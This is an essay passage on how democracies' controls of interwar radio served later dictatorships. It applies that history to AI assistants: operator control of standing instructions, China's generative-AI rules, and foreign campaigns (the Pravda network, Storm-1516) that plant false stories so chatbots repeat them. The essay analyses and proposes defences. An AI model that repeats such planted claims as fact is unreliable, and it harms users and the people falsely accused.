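But publication protects only the model, and most people would use it through a service. Whoever runs that service, writes the model's standing instructions and pays the bills can change its answers without changing the published parameters. The four tests should therefore apply to the operator as well as the developer.

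The operator would also have a record of what each member of the public asked, which no interwar broadcaster had. A BBC under government control could have misled its listeners, but it could not have told ministers which of them sympathised with the strike. As a fifth safeguard, a public assistant would need a legal ban on giving conversations to the government without a court order, and preferably a system that deletes them quickly.

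### Would people use it?

The early BBC had no legal competitor inside Britain, so Reith could give people what he thought was good for them. On Sundays in the 1920s that meant two hours of music in the afternoon, then usually nothing until a religious service at about eight. In the 1930s many listeners switched on Sundays to commercial stations broadcasting from the Continent. A public AI assistant would face that kind of competition every day. The best commercial models are far more capable than Apertus, and many people already have one on their phone.

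Research on public broadcasting gives some reason to think a public assistant could help the people who use it. In *Auntie Knows Best?* (2013), Stuart Soroka and colleagues compared otherwise similar viewers of public and commercial television news in six countries. Those who watched public news generally knew more about current affairs. The advantage varied between countries and seemed to depend on how independent the broadcaster was in law, how much of its funding was public and how large its audience was. The comparison cannot fully rule out that curious people choose public news, and people who know more about the news are not necessarily harder to manipulate.

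The evidence is better on what happens when viewers get a more entertaining alternative. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei used the hill method to study Italian towns that received Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels early, before 1985. The channels then showed mostly light entertainment and almost no news. When Berlusconi entered politics a decade later, his party won about one percentage point more of the vote in these towns. People who had watched the channels as children also did worse on reading and arithmetic tests as adults. Public television was available to all of them, but it did not protect people who watched the commercial channels instead.

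A public assistant would probably do little for most people if they had to choose it themselves. It might do more if schools, libraries and public broadcasters built it into services people already use, and if phone makers had to include it when they offer a choice of assistants. Researchers could also put the same political questions to the public model and the commercial ones and publish the differences in their answers. That would help people who never used the public assistant, although a difference would not by itself show which answer was biased.

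By attracting more pupils, each of these steps would also make the assistant more valuable to a government that wanted to control it. It would be sensible to settle who appoints its board and who can change its instructions while it still has few users, because ministers will have less reason to give up those powers later.

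## State capture: how controls built by democracies served dictatorship

State capture is a government's takeover of an institution meant to serve the public, so that it serves those in power. Viktor Orbán's party had to pass new laws to capture Hungarian broadcasting, but the Nazis could start using German radio on 30 January 1933 under the existing rules. Over the previous ten years, earlier German governments had brought the transmitters, the news and finally the programmes under state control, largely to keep radio away from groups like the Nazis.

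### How Weimar officials built the controls

When the Post Ministry was planning a broadcasting service in 1922, it asked the Interior Ministry what to do about political programmes. Hecht (1995), in *Die modernen Medien der Weimarer Republik*, recounts that postal officials expected radio to spread news further than any newspaper could. They discussed how to censor radio, but not whether the constitution's protection of the press should cover it. The Interior Ministry thought owning the transmitters would not be enough and wanted the state to hold a majority stake in any company that made programmes, partly for "propaganda for the neutral idea of the state". Dussel (2010), in *Deutsche Rundfunkgeschichte*, traces this attitude to the revolution. From 1919, officials treated wireless mainly as a matter of political surveillance.

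Hyperinflation had left the government short of money, so Hans Bredow looked for private investors. Nine regional companies went on the air, beginning with Berlin on 29 October 1923 and ending with Münster on 10 October 1924. They made the programmes, while the Post owned and ran the transmitters.

Over the next two years the state gained control of the companies' business affairs and their news. The companies founded a national holding company, the Reichs-Rundfunk-Gesellschaft (RRG), in which the Post took 51% of the votes. Political news could come only from an agency called Dradag, in which the national government also held 51%.

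In 1926 the Interior Ministry and the state governments agreed on guidelines that began, "Radio serves no party." Each company had to take every political question to a supervisory committee, which usually had one member from the national government and two from the states. It also had to broadcast any news item or talk that a government marked as compulsory, immediately, free of charge and unchanged. The authorities approved the choice of programme director and could have one removed for disobeying the committee.

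Most station managers stayed away from politics to avoid arguments with their committees, but the rules did not exclude all political content equally. In Stuttgart, the committee cut passages from polemical talks by an official of a nationalist farmers' organisation. The Württemberg government restored some of the passages because it feared a "storm of outrage" among farmers.

Radio stations also gave parliament little coverage. The Communists and Nazis wanted them to carry Reichstag debates, but the parties between the two on the political spectrum refused, partly because they did not want to give anyone a platform for propaganda speeches. Their refusal kept their own speeches off the air too. Stations only ever broadcast one full speech from the chamber, by Chancellor Heinrich Brüning in February 1932, and the Reichstag's president arranged that broadcast without telling the members.

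By 1932, a German government that wanted to reach the whole country already had a single network of transmitters, a single source of political news and the right to insert its own announcements. *Broadcasting in Germany* (Giesecke, 1932), written by an RRG director for that year's BBC yearbook, still presented German radio as decentralised, contrasting its separate regional companies with the single British corporation. This was a fair description of the concerts and most of the talks.

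### Papen's reform of 1932

Franz von Papen became chancellor on 1 June 1932 because President Hindenburg chose him, and had very little support in parliament. Latour (1963), in *Goebbels' „Ausserordentliche Rundfunkmassnahmen" 1939-1942*, notes that on the same day Hitler made his support for Papen's cabinet conditional on freedom to use the radio for Nazi propaganda. Ten days after taking office, the government announced a reform of broadcasting that officials had begun preparing before Papen arrived. It made five main changes:

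- The private investors lost their shares. The RRG would hold 51% of each regional company and the states would hold the rest.
- Two national commissioners would supervise the RRG. The postal minister's commissioner handled technology and finance, and the interior minister's handled programmes and news.
- A single state commissioner replaced each supervisory committee. A state could appoint one only in agreement with the interior minister.
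- Dradag closed, and its news service moved into the RRG.
- The RRG took charge of the Deutschlandsender, the station that served the whole country.

The government called this "depoliticisation", because it would keep the parties off the air. The interior minister then ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour", in which ministers defended their policies in supposedly unpolitical speeches. According to Schirn, many unwelcome broadcasters also lost their jobs because of the reform.

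Turning the companies into state property took months. The Deutsches Rundfunkarchiv, the German broadcasting archive, dates the Berlin company's conversion to 20 January 1933. Its *Schlesische Funkstunde A.G* dates the Breslau company's conversion to 24 January, six days before Hitler became chancellor.

### What the Nazis inherited

Hitler's first cabinet had only three Nazis, including himself. The postal minister was not a party member, so the Nazis did not directly control the Post's majority in the RRG. But Wilhelm Frick, a Nazi, became interior minister, and Papen's reform had put programmes and news under that minister's commissioner. A year earlier, the interior ministry would have given Frick much less power over radio.

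| Date | What earlier governments had built | Their purpose | Its use to the Nazis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1892 and 1908 | The state's exclusive right to transmit | Protecting the postal monopoly | Opponents could not legally open a station |
| 1923–24 | Transmitters owned by the Post | Keeping technical control | One network could carry Hitler everywhere |
| 1923–24 | A monthly fee from every listener | Paying for the service | A steady income that did not depend on advertisers |
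| 1925–26 | The Post's majority in the RRG | Coordinating the companies | A head office that could instruct all of them |
| 1926 | Compulsory announcements | Informing the public | Stations had to read them out unaltered |
| 1926 | A single source of political news | Keeping news impartial | Only one newsroom to take over |
| 1932 | The interior minister's commissioner | Keeping the parties off the air | One Nazi minister controlled political programmes |
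| 1932 | Removal of private owners | Securing public control | No outside shareholder could object |

On the evening of 30 January, German stations described the Nazis' torchlight procession through Berlin. Bredow resigned the next day. Within a week, Hitler's American representative also spoke on German radio's regular fortnightly broadcast from Washington. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *N.b.c. Disclaims Responsibility for Nazi Broadcast* (1933) reports that German radio's correspondent there gave him the microphone, and that he described how Americans felt about the new chancellor.

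The first broadcast of one of Hitler's mass meetings was on 10 February. Adena and colleagues count 28 radio appearances by Nazi officials in the five-week election campaign, compared with four in the previous ten years. Opponents had no legal way to answer on the air. On 15 February, Communists in Stuttgart used an axe to cut the cable carrying a speech by Hitler.

Complete control took longer. In March Goebbels became head of a new propaganda ministry, which took over responsibility for radio programmes. In June its radio department had only five people, according to the Studienkreis Rundfunk und Geschichte's *Mitteilungen* (1980). It could direct radio with so few people because the broadcasting companies already had the staff and chain of command. The Nazis dismissed employees they distrusted, imprisoned Bredow, and had full control by the autumn. In April 1934 the Berlin and Breslau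 companies became branches of the RRG.

The party also had its own organisation of officials, called radio wardens. Hadamovsky (1934), in *Nazi Radio Wardens*, explained why it had needed one. Any group could start a newspaper, but radio's central direction "made any influence from outside impossible through ordinary means". So before 1933 the Nazis organised the audience instead, and wardens encouraged listeners to laugh at ministers' speeches or switch them off. After January 1933 the wardens promoted the government's broadcasts and arranged for people to listen in groups.

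The estimates for the 1930 election contradict Hadamovsky's boast that the wardens had made the republic's radio propaganda almost useless. But his complaint about central control is evidence that such control had kept the Nazis out of radio.

### The People's Receiver

To reach households without a radio, the government had manufacturers produce a cheap standard set, the *Volksempfänger* or People's Receiver, and fixed its price at 76 marks. Based on wages given by Adena and colleagues, this was about 76 hours' pay for a skilled worker and twice that for an unskilled one. The model number, VE301, commemorated the date Hitler became chancellor. ABS-CBN's *Nazi radio propaganda turns 100* reports that 100,000 sets sold at the Berlin radio exhibition that August, and that the listeners' fee of two marks a month went to Goebbels's ministry.

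The People's Receiver could pick up foreign stations, contrary to a common belief. It had an ordinary dial for the medium and long waves that most European stations used. It could not receive short waves, and its simple circuit was poor at picking out distant signals. But with a good aerial, especially after dark, owners could hear stations in neighbouring countries and later the BBC's German service. When war began, the government made listening to foreign stations a crime, which would have been unnecessary if the sets could not receive them.

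The simplest explanation for the missing short-wave band is that a better receiver would have cost more. But the cheap design probably helped German propaganda anyway, since the nearest German station was the easiest to hear.

### Did the rules that were meant to save democracy help destroy it?

In *A Lesson From 1930s Germany* (2019), the historian Heidi Tworek argues that Bredow and his colleagues extended state control of radio because they feared that political broadcasts would provoke uprisings, and so built what Goebbels needed. She also thinks that people misread Goebbels's boast of August 1933, in which he credited both the radio and the aeroplane. She argues that the aeroplane helped the Nazis win power by letting Hitler fly from rally to rally in 1932, and that radio helped them keep it.

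Tworek advises lawmakers to "democracy-proof" new rules for the media by imagining each rule in the hands of a government they fear. A French law against hate speech might look safe under Emmanuel Macron but dangerous under Marine Le Pen. She recommends transparency rules before controls on content, a lasting role for civil society in regulation, and rules that do not entrench the largest companies.

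In *Agencies of disruption*, a review of Tworek's book on German news, Stuttaford (2019) writes that he would not trust even respectable governments with laws that restrict speech online. Tworek does not go that far and still wants governments to regulate social media.

The fate of the newspapers counts against her thesis. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Writing the News*, Germany had 4,700 newspapers across the political spectrum before the Nazi takeover. The state owned almost none of them, yet within months the propaganda ministry was giving them daily instructions. The museum counts up to 1,100 surviving papers near the end of the war. About half still had private or institutional owners, but they printed what the ministry allowed. Adena and colleagues therefore overstate the closures, though not the loss of independence, when they write that all the independent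 papers had closed by the summer of 1933. If private newspapers could not resist, private radio companies would hardly have done better.

The Nazis used the radio on their first evening in office, but they needed more time and force to subdue the press. They banned papers, seized printing works, arrested editors and threatened the rest. They controlled radio only weeks or months before they controlled the press, but that period included the last election in which Germans could vote for other parties, and radio seems to have helped the Nazis in it.

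The Nazis also used inherited powers to suppress newspapers. The decree that suspended press freedom after the Reichstag fire in February 1933 relied on the president's emergency powers under the constitution. Earlier chancellors had used those powers against Nazi and Communist papers. This is a reason to apply Tworek's argument to emergency powers as well as to broadcasting rules.

A second objection is that the controls worked. State radio seems to have reduced the Nazi vote in 1930, and a commercial system might have sold Hitler airtime or let a sympathetic businessman buy stations for him. Alfred Hugenberg's nationalist news agency shows that this danger was real. He offered subsidies to struggling small papers if they took its service, and many readers of supposedly neutral papers did not know they were getting his version of events.

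This is good evidence that control of radio had benefits, but it does not justify every control the republic built. The 1930 result came two years before Papen removed the private investors and the supervisory committees. The government had kept the Nazis off the air without either change.

Calling Papen's reform an attempt to save democracy is also generous. Tworek emphasises Bredow, who did want to protect the republic and lost his freedom after 1933, but Papen ruled without a parliamentary majority and in July 1932 deposed the elected government of Prussia, the largest state. Democrats built most of the controls, but a government already dismantling democracy made the last change. This makes the warning more serious, because the republic was partly captured before Hitler took office. Papen's officials could present their reform as a tidier version of rules that democrats had accepted.

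### Soviet, Italian and Japanese radio

The Bolsheviks were in power before regular broadcasting began, so they never had to take radio over from anyone. By 1940 wired loudspeakers, which had no dial, made up more than four fifths of Soviet receiving equipment. They were cheap and easy to maintain, so control was not the only reason for using them. But after Germany invaded in June 1941, the government ordered people to hand in their ordinary radios, while the loudspeakers went on working. Soviet listeners could then no longer tune in to foreign stations, as Germans with a People's Receiver still could, illegally.

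Mussolini had been prime minister for nearly two years when regular broadcasting began in Italy in October 1924. His government gave a private company a monopoly and required it to carry official announcements. News needed official approval unless it came from the Stefani agency, which the government already controlled. EIAR, which also had private shareholders, took over in 1927 and at first broadcast mostly music. By the mid-1930s, a daily programme praised the regime's achievements, and the authorities were putting receivers in rural schools because few villagers owned one.

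Japan's first three stations opened in 1925 as separate non-profit associations. The next year the Communications Ministry made them merge into NHK, a monopoly funded by listeners' fees. NHK was legally private, but the ministry approved its budget and senior appointments, checked scripts in advance and could cut off a speaker mid-sentence. Party politicians led Japan's governments until 1932. The military-dominated cabinets that followed could use NHK for war propaganda without changing who owned it.

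Japan's case is closer to Germany's than to Italy's or the Soviet Union's, because officials in a partly democratic system wrote the controls that a more authoritarian one later used. By 1933 a single organisation controlled broadcasting in each of the four countries, ministers or their officials could choose or remove its managers, and news came through an official channel. No independent court or regulator could overrule the government. Private ownership in Italy and Japan made little difference, because the owners depended on the state for their monopoly.

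Britain complicates the comparison because its ministers had similar powers over the BBC. Competitive elections, a critical press and ministers' belief that open control would lose them support did more than the BBC's charter to keep it from becoming a propaganda service. A regulator cannot create these protections by writing a better charter, or assume that the next government will still feel bound by them.

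### What could a hostile successor do on its first day?

Papen's reform replaced the supervisory committees in the 1926 German rules with single commissioners, whom the states could appoint only with the minister's agreement. Had Frick taken office under the 1926 rules, he could still have sent every station a compulsory announcement, but any committee member could have objected and kept it off the air until the governments represented on the committee decided. Frick would have appointed only one member in three. Prussia would not have resisted, since its elected government had gone, but Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden kept their own governments until March and might have delayed him for much of the election campaign.

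This suggests testing any power over what people hear by asking what a hostile successor could do with it on the first day in office. The successor in this test took office legally, has passed no new law and can fill only the posts open to ministers. A power is dangerous if that person could change what the public hears by giving an order, nobody could refuse in time to matter, and the public would not find out.

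The test measures only the danger of a rule, not its benefits, so it cannot by itself determine whether the rule is worth having. The 1926 rules, for example, do fairly badly on it but may have reduced the Nazi vote. The test is also of little use once a government is willing to arrest judges, because no wording of a rule can then protect anyone. It is most useful for the early weeks, when courts and elections still function and delay can affect the result.

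Tworek's examples from social media differ sharply on this test. A 2019 Singaporean law lets ministers order companies to correct or remove statements that they consider false and against the public interest. A hostile minister could use it against a critic within hours, and the critic would have to challenge the order afterwards. Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act, which EU rules have since largely replaced, made large platforms remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. The threat of fines encouraged platforms to remove too much, but a minister could not order a post removed, and a hostile successor would have had to widen the criminal law before using the act against critics.

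### China's rules for generative AI

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

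A technical document of February 2024 turned these duties into measurable tests. Each provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, but no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system. Most German station managers in the 1920s complied by keeping politics off the air, but a chatbot company cannot do the same, because its model has to give acceptable answers to political questions. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 continues this approach.

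China's leaders do not face competitive elections, so a hostile successor there would more likely be a rival within the party. The test is more useful to a democracy thinking of copying the rules. A new government could change the list of forbidden subjects on its first day, and the companies would already have the filters, test questions and staff to enforce the new list. Retraining a model would take longer, but a company can change a filter or a standing instruction in hours. Users would see only a slightly different answer or another refusal. This is worse than compulsory announcements on German radio, which listeners could at least hear and discuss.

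More recent Chinese rules mix this kind of power with milder ones:

- **Labels.** Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and hidden marks in the files that identify the provider. A successor could not change a chatbot's opinions with a visible label. But a provider that gives users unlabelled content at their request must keep records for at least six months, and those could help officials find an anonymous critic.
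- **The Cybersecurity Law.** Amendments in force since January 2026 promise state support for AI research and closer monitoring of its risks. They also raise the maximum fine for failing to stop prohibited content to 10 million yuan. The higher fine gives whoever defines "prohibited" more power over companies, without any change in the definition.
- **Human-like chatbots.** A draft that was open for comment until January 2026 would have providers watch for emotional dependence, remind people to take a break after two hours, and bring in a human if a user threatened suicide. It also repeated the political content rules. A successor would get both from the same regulator, although a reminder to take a break does not require anyone to police political opinions.

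### Powers over AI models in democracies

No democracy has a duty as broad as China's, but some officials can already pressure AI companies quickly. A hostile successor in the United States could use the export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June 2026 to threaten a company over its chatbot's political answers. The company might give in before a court heard the case, and outsiders might never learn of the threat. By this test, export control is among the most dangerous American powers, although no law describes it as control of speech.

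The American government's contract rules are less dangerous because they apply only to models that agencies buy. But from the first day, an official could privately decide what counts as "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model for producing it.

The EU's ban on manipulative AI is harder to abuse because it is narrow, though its narrowness also lets some political manipulation escape it. A hostile national government might appoint a friendly regulator and have it open an investigation at once, which could frighten a small company. But the regulator could not impose a fine without meeting the ban's harm threshold, and the company could go to court.

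### A duty to publish

Suppose instead that a law required large AI companies to publish the standing instructions for their chatbots, and any request from an official to change them. A new minister could not use this law to alter the chatbots' answers. Journalists, rival parties and everyone else could read the instructions and any request the minister made to change them. If the government stopped enforcing the law, people would notice that companies had stopped publishing.

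The duty to publish instructions could still help a vindictive government. The instructions would show which companies had refused to adjust their models, and officials could harass those companies over small omissions. It would be safer for a court to set the penalties than for a minister to do so. The greatest danger would come from extending the duty to users' conversations, because a ministry that held them could immediately search them for its opponents. Researchers who need samples should therefore get them without names and from someone other than the government.

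A duty to publish is also much weaker than the Weimar controls were, and would not have kept any Nazi speeches off the air in 1930. A democracy that relied on it alone would accept more propaganda from its enemies while they were in opposition, but would leave them fewer controls to take over if they won.

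## Propaganda across borders

Every rule described so far binds only people a government can reach, and interwar governments could not reach stations abroad. German officials kept Communists off every German station, but from 1929 Radio Moscow broadcast to Germany in German. Medium waves, which most domestic stations used, carried hundreds of kilometres after dark. Short waves bounced off the upper atmosphere, often more than once, so a modest transmitter could be heard on another continent, though the sound faded and crackled.

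Stations also became much more powerful. Europe had 123 long- and medium-wave stations in 1926, with a combined power of 116 kilowatts, according to figures that Grandin reprints. By the start of 1937 it had 342, with a combined power of 7,020 kilowatts.

### Agreements between neighbours

European broadcasters founded the International Broadcasting Union in 1925. That year it appealed to broadcasters and governments not to let anyone use radio to damage international relations, and its members later made a "gentlemen's agreement" to the same effect. Nobody could enforce the agreement, and by the late 1930s the union was leaving political content to governments.

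Governments cooperated much better on frequencies than on propaganda. In April 1939, 31 of them signed a plan to fit 400 European stations into 139 wavelengths. Interference hurts both stations, so both sides gain from an agreement. Propaganda mainly harms the country it is aimed at, so the sender has much less reason to stop.

In 1931 Germany and Poland signed what Grandin calls a radio non-aggression pact, after a broadcast in which clowns at a German circus made jokes about Poles. Each side promised not to offend the "national sentiment" of the other's listeners, and to take special care with programmes in the other's language. The pact became a model for others in Europe and South America. Such a pact could work while both governments wanted good relations, because each could hear the other's breaches and reply in kind, but it was useless once one of them wanted war. On 31 August 1939,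 SS men posing as Poles seized the German station at Gleiwitz and broadcast a short message in Polish, to help give Hitler an excuse to invade the next day.

### The convention of 1936

Poland had also asked for a general agreement. Diplomats at the League of Nations spoke of "moral disarmament", the idea that countries would not give up their weapons while newspapers and radio taught people to hate their neighbours. *The League of Nations and the Mass Media* (Nordenstreng and Seppä, 1986) describes a memorandum of September 1931 in which Poland suggested punishing people who wrote false reports and creating an international tribunal to discipline journalists. Plans for the press came to little, partly because governments such as Sweden's would not compromise press freedom. Radio was an easier subject for a treaty, since most European governments already owned or licensed their stations.

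Delegates from 37 governments met in Geneva in September 1936. The League of Nations (1937) published their agreement as the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*.

Article 1 obliges each member to stop any broadcast from its territory that harms international understanding and incites people anywhere to acts "incompatible with the internal order" or security of a member's territory. The broadcast need not be false. The rule therefore protects bad governments as well as good ones, since a truthful appeal to people living under a dictatorship to go on strike could break it.

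Article 2 forbids incitement to war against another member, or to acts likely to lead to war. It is the easiest article to defend but also easy to evade, because a government preparing to attack usually tells its people that the other side is about to attack them.

Article 3 requires members to stop any broadcast likely to harm international understanding if those responsible know, or ought to know, that it is incorrect. Members must also have incorrect statements corrected as soon as possible "by the most effective means", even if the mistake is discovered only afterwards.

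Article 3 probably does not cover misleading omissions. On 27 September 1938, during the crisis over Czechoslovakia, British stations broadcast a translation of a speech by the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain. According to Grandin, the translation left out his assurance that Britain's military precautions did not mean it had decided on war. Foreign listeners could have drawn the dangerous conclusion that it had, even if nothing they heard was false.

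Article 4 requires stations to check their news about international relations, especially in a crisis. Article 6 requires governments to write the convention's duties into the charters and licences of independent broadcasters. This worried the British Foreign Office. Goldberg (2006), in *Transnational Communication and Defamatory Speech*, quotes an official who warned that Article 4 would raise "a very big question with the BBC", because the Foreign Office had to be careful not to seem to censor news. A government needed more control over its own broadcasters to keep its promise to other countries.

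If diplomacy could not settle a dispute, Article 7 sent it to arbitration or a court. Any party could take it to the Permanent Court of International Justice if all the parties had accepted the court's statute. Members could first agree to consult a League committee, which the conference thought should report within six weeks. By comparison, 18 days passed in 1938 between Hitler's speech threatening Czechoslovakia on 12 September and the Munich agreement that broke the country up.

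### Who joined

Twenty-eight states signed the convention, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union. Italy's delegation left the day before the conference ended. In a letter printed in the League of Nations' *Final Act* (1936), the delegation gave no reason and wished the convention as many members as possible. Germany and Japan never signed, nor did Poland, which attended the conference. According to *Fake News and International Law* (Baade, 2018), the United States sympathised but stayed out because of its constitutional protection of free speech.

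Several signatories qualified their commitments. Belgium declared that the convention did not affect any right to jam improper broadcasts. Spain, two months into its civil war, reserved the right to stop hostile propaganda "by all possible means" if the official procedure was too slow. The Soviet Union claimed a right to retaliate while a dispute was pending, and held that the convention created no formal obligations between members without diplomatic relations. It did not ratify the convention before the Second World War.

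The convention needed six ratifications to take effect. Five of the first six came from Britain, Australia, India, New Zealand and South Africa, and the other from Denmark, according to the treaty record in the United Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*. The convention took effect on 2 April 1938, three weeks after Germany annexed Austria, a signatory.

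Critics at the time said that the states likely to ratify would not have broadcast aggressive propaganda anyway. That seems broadly right, and membership alone would not have restrained Germany or Italy. The convention relied on each government to stop broadcasts from its own territory, and these two governments were ordering them.

### Jamming, listening bans and counter-broadcasting

A government that could not get a foreign station closed could try to drown it out by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Grandin thought Soviet jamming had disrupted many German and Italian broadcasts in the autumn of 1938. But he quotes a newspaper's radio correspondent who observed that jamming easily spoils music, while listeners can usually make out some speech if the station is near and powerful enough. Jamming can also spoil reception in neighbouring countries, and it blocks true reports along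 with false ones, although listeners can at least hear that someone is interfering.

Germany went further on 1 September 1939 and made it a crime to listen to foreign stations deliberately. The normal penalty was penal servitude, but courts could impose the death penalty in serious cases of spreading foreign news that might weaken the nation's resistance. Prosecutors could act only at the Gestapo's request, so the secret police decided who could be prosecuted. Courts convicted hundreds of people a year, often because a neighbour or relative had informed on them. Many Germans still listened with the volume turned down.

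Britain mostly answered foreign propaganda with broadcasts of its own. An Italian station at Bari was attacking British policy in Arabic, and in January 1938 the BBC began an Arabic service to compete with it. British officials also planned to broadcast German-language programmes into Germany from Radio Luxembourg. Goldberg reports the charge that such activities broke the convention within a few years of Britain signing it.

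The charge is stronger against disguised programmes than against an open news service. Articles 1 and 2 protect only members, so Britain had no obligations to Germany or Italy under them. Article 3 has no such limit, but an accurate Arabic bulletin would not have breached it. Counter-broadcasting also left listeners free to compare the two sides, which jamming and listening bans were meant to prevent. But it reached only those who chose to tune in.

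### The Soviet revival and Western withdrawal

The United Nations took over the League's administrative role in 1946. The General Assembly later asked for a protocol that would also ban "unfair attacks or slanders against other peoples". The secretary-general circulated a draft, but it never took effect.

The Soviet Union finally sent in its ratification in October 1982, while it was jamming Western stations that broadcast in Russian. It rejected compulsory arbitration and reserved the right to take "any measures" to protect its interests. Other communist states followed with similar terms. In an internal paper found by Baade, East German officials recommended joining. They expected the convention to help against Western "subversive propaganda" and thought East Germany would not have to change any of its laws.

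Britain objected that it could not accept the Soviet refusal of arbitration. France gave notice of withdrawal in 1984, saying that the convention did not seem compatible with its new broadcasting law. Australia and Britain gave notice in 1985, and the United States, which had never joined, welcomed the departures. Baade treats the withdrawals as a response to the Soviet move. This is plausible for France, Australia and Britain, but the Netherlands had given notice 18 days before the Soviet papers arrived.

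Article 1 would have covered some Western broadcasts. In 1956 some Hungarian programmes on Radio Free Europe, which the United States secretly funded, gave rebels tactical advice, and one implied that Western help might come. But the Soviet Union sometimes interpreted "interference" so broadly that even ordinary news about a communist country could count as interference.

More than thirty states, including Russia, still belong to the convention, though no state has ever enforced it. Baade argues that its language is broad enough to cover the internet, and he thinks its distinction between false and distorted news is still useful. He argues that governments can legitimately forbid deliberate falsehoods but should tolerate distorted news, which arranges true facts misleadingly, because a ban would be too easy to abuse. He considers a free press, prompt official information and a right of reply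 better answers to distorted news.

Baade's main example is the case of a 13-year-old Russian-German girl who disappeared in Berlin for about 30 hours in January 2016. Russian state television reported her aunt's claim that foreigners had abducted and raped her. German police said this had not happened. The Russian-funded outlets RT and Sputnik reported the official findings but presented the case as evidence of a refugee crisis out of control. Hundreds of people demonstrated in Berlin. Baade concludes that this coverage was distortion and did not break Article 3.

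That interpretation avoids censorship, but it leaves a large gap because a broadcaster can spread a falsehood by accurately quoting someone who believes it. Baade also concedes that false news mostly comes from informal websites and individual users, whose government ties are hard to prove. Established outlets are easier to identify, but they tend to produce distorted news instead.

### Should foreign governments have jammed RTLM?

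The 1936 convention relies on each government to stop dangerous broadcasts from its own territory. But in Rwanda in 1994, the authorities were organising the genocide that the radio station RTLM encouraged.

Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, wanted the station silenced. In May a senior Pentagon official, Frank Wisner, advised the White House against jamming it. He argued that the mountains would make jamming less effective, that international agreements complicated it, and that the only suitable American aircraft cost about $8,500 an hour to fly and needed protection. At that price, flying one continuously through the hundred days of the genocide would have cost about $20 million. Some American officials also raised concerns about freedom of speech and Rwanda's sovereignty.

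The free speech objection is weak, since the Genocide Convention of 1948 makes direct and public incitement to genocide a crime, and RTLM was telling listeners where to find people to kill. The practical objections are more serious. RTLM could move its transmitter, and militia leaders could still give orders face to face. Researchers also disagree about how much of the violence the station caused. But jamming would have cost about $20 million, and it could have been worthwhile even if it had disrupted only some of the broadcasts.

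The Soviet Union could have used a general right to jam "dangerous" propaganda to justify blocking Western broadcasts. A narrower rule could allow jamming only while mass killing is under way, when a station is directing or urging the killers and its own government will not act. The UN Security Council should authorise the jamming where possible, though a veto could lead to more deaths. Peacekeepers should also have their own radio station, which Roméo Dallaire's UN force lacked during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda.

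### Foreign influence through chatbots

Foreign governments can now influence people through AI in several ways. A popular assistant from abroad is the closest equivalent to a foreign radio station. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one in January 2025 that refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. A government can also use models to run fake accounts. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University examined documents from another Chinese company, GoLaxy, describing software that profiles people and writes messages tailored to them. GoLaxy disputed this description, and the documents do not show whether the messages persuaded anyone.

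Another method is to publish false stories that other countries' chatbots will find and repeat. Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, published millions of articles in 2024, although few people visited the sites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later tested four chatbots and found such claims in only about 5% of answers, mainly on subjects with few reliable sources. The rate seems to depend heavily on what the tester asks.

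On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The video, probably made with AI, had more than 850,000 views within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the research firm Graphika and others traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar falsehood about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024.

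By the next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation when NewsGuard asked about it. The AI summary above Google's search results was repeating it too, and cited pages that did not mention the accusation. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) published a denial from the real former student on 21 October, but for some hours before that the chatbots had little reliable material to find.

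It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or merely benefited from them. NewsGuard's test didn't measure how many voters asked the question, and the video may have reached far more people than the chatbots' answers did. But a user who asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true may trust the answer more than a stranger's post.

The 1936 convention would not have helped, because the United States is not a member, though Russia is. Even a member would have had to show that the video came from Russian territory and harmed international understanding. A chatbot's reply that someone had accused Talarico would also have been literally true, because the video did accuse him.

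### Which responses could work now?

| Interwar response | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gentlemen's agreement | Companies warn each other about fake accounts and planted stories | Binds only those that take part |
| Pact between two states | A promise not to target each other's elections | Covert groups can act for a government that denies involvement |
| Jamming | Blocking a foreign chatbot or website | Blocks accurate answers too, and people can run open-weight models at home |
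| Ban on listening | Punishing people for using a foreign chatbot | The police would have to monitor what people do on their computers |
| Counter-broadcasting | Publishing accurate information where chatbots will find it | May come too late |
| Duty to correct | Correcting a false answer and notifying the users who received it | Someone must decide what is false |

The duty to correct in Article 3 looks the most promising, because AI companies could carry it out better than radio stations could. A station's correction reached only the people listening when it aired, and many of those it had misled never heard it. A company that keeps chat logs can find the conversations in which its assistant repeated a fabricated accusation and automatically add a correction to each, without telling the government or the candidate which users had asked. Users who were not logged in would probably miss the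 correction.

The rule should cover fabricated sources as well as false statements. Otherwise it would not cover "he has been accused" when the source of the accusation is made up. It should apply only to specific claims that someone can check, and not to one-sided arguments, so that it doesn't become a tool of censorship. The person accused could send evidence to the company and appeal its decision to a court. Ministers should have no power to order a correction.

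Corrections come after the damage, so companies also need something like Article 4's duty to check news in a crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that chatbots should warn users when information on a subject is scarce or poorly sourced. A chatbot asked about Talarico on the first morning could have said that the only source was an unconfirmed video from an anonymous account. Chatbots would sometimes give the same warning about a genuine whistleblower's video, but people could still watch it and judge for themselves.

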